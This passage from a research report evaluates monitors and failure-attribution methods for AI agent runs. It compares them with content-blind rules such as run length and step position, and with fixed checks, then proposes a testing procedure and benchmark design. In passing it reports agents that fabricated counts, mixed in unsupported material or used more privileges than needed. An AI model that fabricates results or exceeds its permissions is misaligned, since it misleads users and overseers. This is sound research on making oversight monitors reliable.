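The verified share also depends on what counts as an irreversible step. On failed software repairs, replay found such a step in 7.6% of runs if the correct repair had to pass the tests afterwards. The share rose to 52.4% when the repair only had to be applicable to the changed code.

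### Always naming the last step

When most labels mark the point where an agent gave up, always choosing the last step is hard to beat. On three sets of failures dominated by giving up, this rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, while choosing the step with the most unusual activations was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. Some runs were too short to test anything, including 14 of the 34 failures in the second set, which had only one step.

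Language-model judges also did worse than the rule, partly because they were looking for a different step from the one labeled. On longer runs, GPT-4o often chose one of the first two steps, apparently trying to identify the root cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral Small, that unfinished tasks are labeled at the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

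On 38 failures with a verified step, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the 42.5% expected from random guessing. Guessing does this well only because the runs are very short. The position rule's confidence interval is wide, from 28.9% to 60.5%, so it may still have a moderate advantage. Still, the scores of up to 96% clearly came from the labelling convention.

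The convention affects live monitors too. If the label is on the last step, an alarm ten steps earlier looks premature, even if the agent was already failing.

### Scoring the gain over a content-blind rule

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best content-blind rule:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best content-blind rule.

The calculation needs only the labelled step and the length of each run. The researcher first scores three rules, one that always names the first step, one the middle and one the last, along with random guessing as a reference. To avoid choosing and scoring a rule on the same runs, the researcher picks the best of the three on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and averages over many random splits. A confidence interval and a permutation test then show whether the gain could be due to chance. A researcher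 who tests several methods also corrects for the number of comparisons.

Naagarajan and Streif applied the idea to published results on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs with labelled mistakes. An algorithm had designed the agent teams in 126 of the runs, and always guessing that the mistake was in the first step was right 15.9% of the time. People had designed the teams in the other 58, and always guessing the last step was right 12.1% of the time.

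| System | Team design | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm | 51.6% | 36 | 25 to 46 |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Algorithm | 42.9% | 27 | 16 to 37 |
| CORRECT | Algorithm | 38.1% | 22 | 12 to 33 |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Algorithm | 37.3% | 21 | 11 to 32 |
| Best method in the original study | Algorithm | 25.4% | 10 | −1 to 19 |
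| CHIEF | People | 29.3% | 17 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | People | 27.6% | 16 | 2 to 29 |
| AgenTracer | People | 20.7% | 9 | −5 to 21 |
| CORRECT | People | 17.2% | 5 | −7 to 17 |
| Best method in the original study | People | 8.6% | −3 | −14 to 7 |

Six of the ten results still show a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Naagarajan and Streif had only these systems' published accuracies, not their predictions for individual runs. None of the methods they ran themselves kept a significant gain on agent runs after correction. The only methods that kept one on any task were language models looking for the first wrong step in written maths solutions.

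The gain also depends on which rules the researcher tries. On the algorithm-designed teams, always naming the second step was right 26.0% of the time, far more often than always naming the first, middle or last. This beats the best method in the original study, and using this rule as the baseline cuts GPT-4o's gain from 14 points to 4. RAFFLES, CORRECT and both versions of AgenTracer still score well above the rule.

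### Runs from other projects

A monitor can perform much worse on data its author didn't create. On AFTraj-2K, Dubey's monitor ranked runs fairly well but detected only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, partly because most failures ended soon after onset.

A rule that looks only at run length might have done better. Dubey excluded runs with fewer than four steps, which left 1,111 good runs and 771 failures. Compared with the totals that Zhang and colleagues report, this filter removed 31% of the failures and about 4% of the good runs. If both studies counted the same runs, flagging every run that ends before its fourth step would detect those failures with a false alarm rate of about 4%. Such a rule can raise an alarm only when the run ends, but it shows how informative run length is in this collection.

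In AFTraj-2K, a tool error also reveals that a run failed, because Zhang and colleagues removed every successful run that contained one. A rule that flags any tool error would therefore raise no false alarms in this dataset. In practice, agents often hit an error, correct it and finish the task, and the rule would wrongly flag those runs.

Dubey's monitor detected 31% of the runs labelled unsafe in ATBench. It caught 51% of those where the agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. ATBench doesn't label when a run becomes unsafe, so it can't be used to measure how early the monitor raised its alarms.

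Natural failures were even harder to detect. Dubey found 11 failures among 30 runs at a high sampling temperature. Seven agents stopped without an answer, three invented a count, and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, which means they tended to score failed runs as more normal than successful ones. With so few runs, an AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.11 from chance alone, so the low scores don't prove that the ranking was reversed. But they provide no evidence that monitors that detect injected faults also detect natural failures. A simple check for a missing final answer caught all seven runs that stopped without one and raised no false alarms.

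Dubey then planned a larger study of fabrication and decided in advance that it needed at least ten cases. Only two appeared in 55 runs, so Dubey made no claim about detection.

### Fixed checks as a baseline

Dubey also compared the monitor with the fixed checks of totals and required calls described earlier, on the same runs where possible.

| Runs | Totals check | Both checks | Monitor | False alarms, checks | False alarms, monitor |
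|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 60% | 96% | 54% | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| High temperature | 65% | 96% | 40% | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Later runs on new tasks | 54% | 93% | – | 0 of 64 | – |

The totals check alone caught slightly more failures than the monitor at normal temperature, and it raised no false alarms. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in the first set of runs, so the last row is the fairest measure of their accuracy. With no false alarms in 64 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%.

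The checks have an advantage because they encode what a correct run must contain, while the monitor models only what normal runs look like. Where such checks are possible, an operator should write them first and then measure how many additional failures a monitor catches.

### A test procedure

An operator should begin by reading some good and bad runs side by side and plotting their step scores. Differences in length, formatting or writing style may show which runs are bad. Reading also reveals wrong labels, such as a run labeled "normal" that ends in an apology.

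The next step is to put simple rules through the same test as the monitor, including rules based on the length of the run, the position of the step, and one-line conditions such as "any tool error" or "the same call three times in a row". For live alarms, the length rule can use only the steps so far, because nobody knows the final length in advance. Kumar and colleagues, for example, tested CURA against a token count and an alarm at step 40.

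Flagging every run is another useful baseline, especially for F1 scores. Rahman and colleagues tested six language models as judges on 600 software runs, 306 of which contained a mistake. Flagging all 600 would give an F1 of 67.5%, which is higher than five of the six judges scored. On 721 terminal runs, flagging every run would give 85.7%, and the best judge scored 88.2%. The judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than the leading models of late 2026.

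As with calibration, related runs should all go in either the training data or the test data. Zhang and colleagues kept each good run together with its altered copies. The operator should also report results for each task separately, because pooled results can hide opposite patterns. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, ranking runs by transcript length gave an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on shop tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it studied took more steps on harder tasks. Whether it found failed runs to be longer depended on whether it compared one agent's runs across tasks or different agents on the same task.

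A test should report detection rates by time scale, by number of steps after onset and by run length. Advani's detector had an F1 of 0.96 on runs of two to five steps and 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a steeper decline for methods that identify the critical step in a failed run. Existing methods fell from 35–50% accuracy on short runs to below 15% on long ones, while the paper's own method stayed above 20%. The chance of guessing the critical step at random also falls, from 10% in a run of ten steps to 1% in a run of 100, so each length group needs its own content-blind score.

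Precision should be calculated using the failure rate expected in deployment, because most test sets contain a far higher share of failures. TrajAD's scores imply false alarms on roughly 17% of normal runs, and Trajectory Guard's imply about 5%. If 1% of runs were bad, about one in 20 of TrajAD's alarms would be correct, compared with about one in six of Trajectory Guard's.

The final test should use an agent whose runs weren't used to build the monitor. Testing with the old threshold shows what happens if the agent changes unnoticed, and testing again after recalibration shows whether the method still works. A held-out split of AFTraj-2K isn't suitable for either test, because one model, GPT-5.4-mini, produced all its runs.

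If an alarm triggers a repair, the operator should also test the repair against a control group. Dubey returned 55 wrong runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed. This fixed 45% of them, but retrying from the same step without the message fixed 16%, so only the 29-point difference is evidence that the message helped.

### What a benchmark for several time scales would need

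None of these collections can properly test a monitor for spikes, loops and slow drift together. AFTraj-2K's runs are too short to contain a drift over 100 steps. TRAVERSE, the benchmark Rahman and colleagues released, has runs of up to 200 steps, but it marks individual steps as correct or incorrect, and every step in a slow drift may be marked correct.

A benchmark would need runs of several hundred steps, with labels for where each failure begins and ends. For gradual failures, annotators could mark a range of possible onsets instead of a single step. The benchmark should also include the same change in the agent's goal at different speeds, for example in one step, over 20 steps and over 100. Comparing a monitor's results across these speeds would separate the effect of time scale from the effect of the type of fault.

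The normal runs need as much care as the bad ones and should include errors that the agent corrected, long test phases and users who change their request. If a language model rewrites steps in the bad runs, it should also make harmless edits to some normal runs, so that a monitor can't succeed by recognising the model's writing style. Natural failures should form a separate test set, because good results on injected faults may not carry over to them.

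Such a benchmark would have to be large. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 bad runs, so testing three time scales on three agents would take about 900. Each agent would also need at least 299 normal runs to certify a 1% false-alarm limit.
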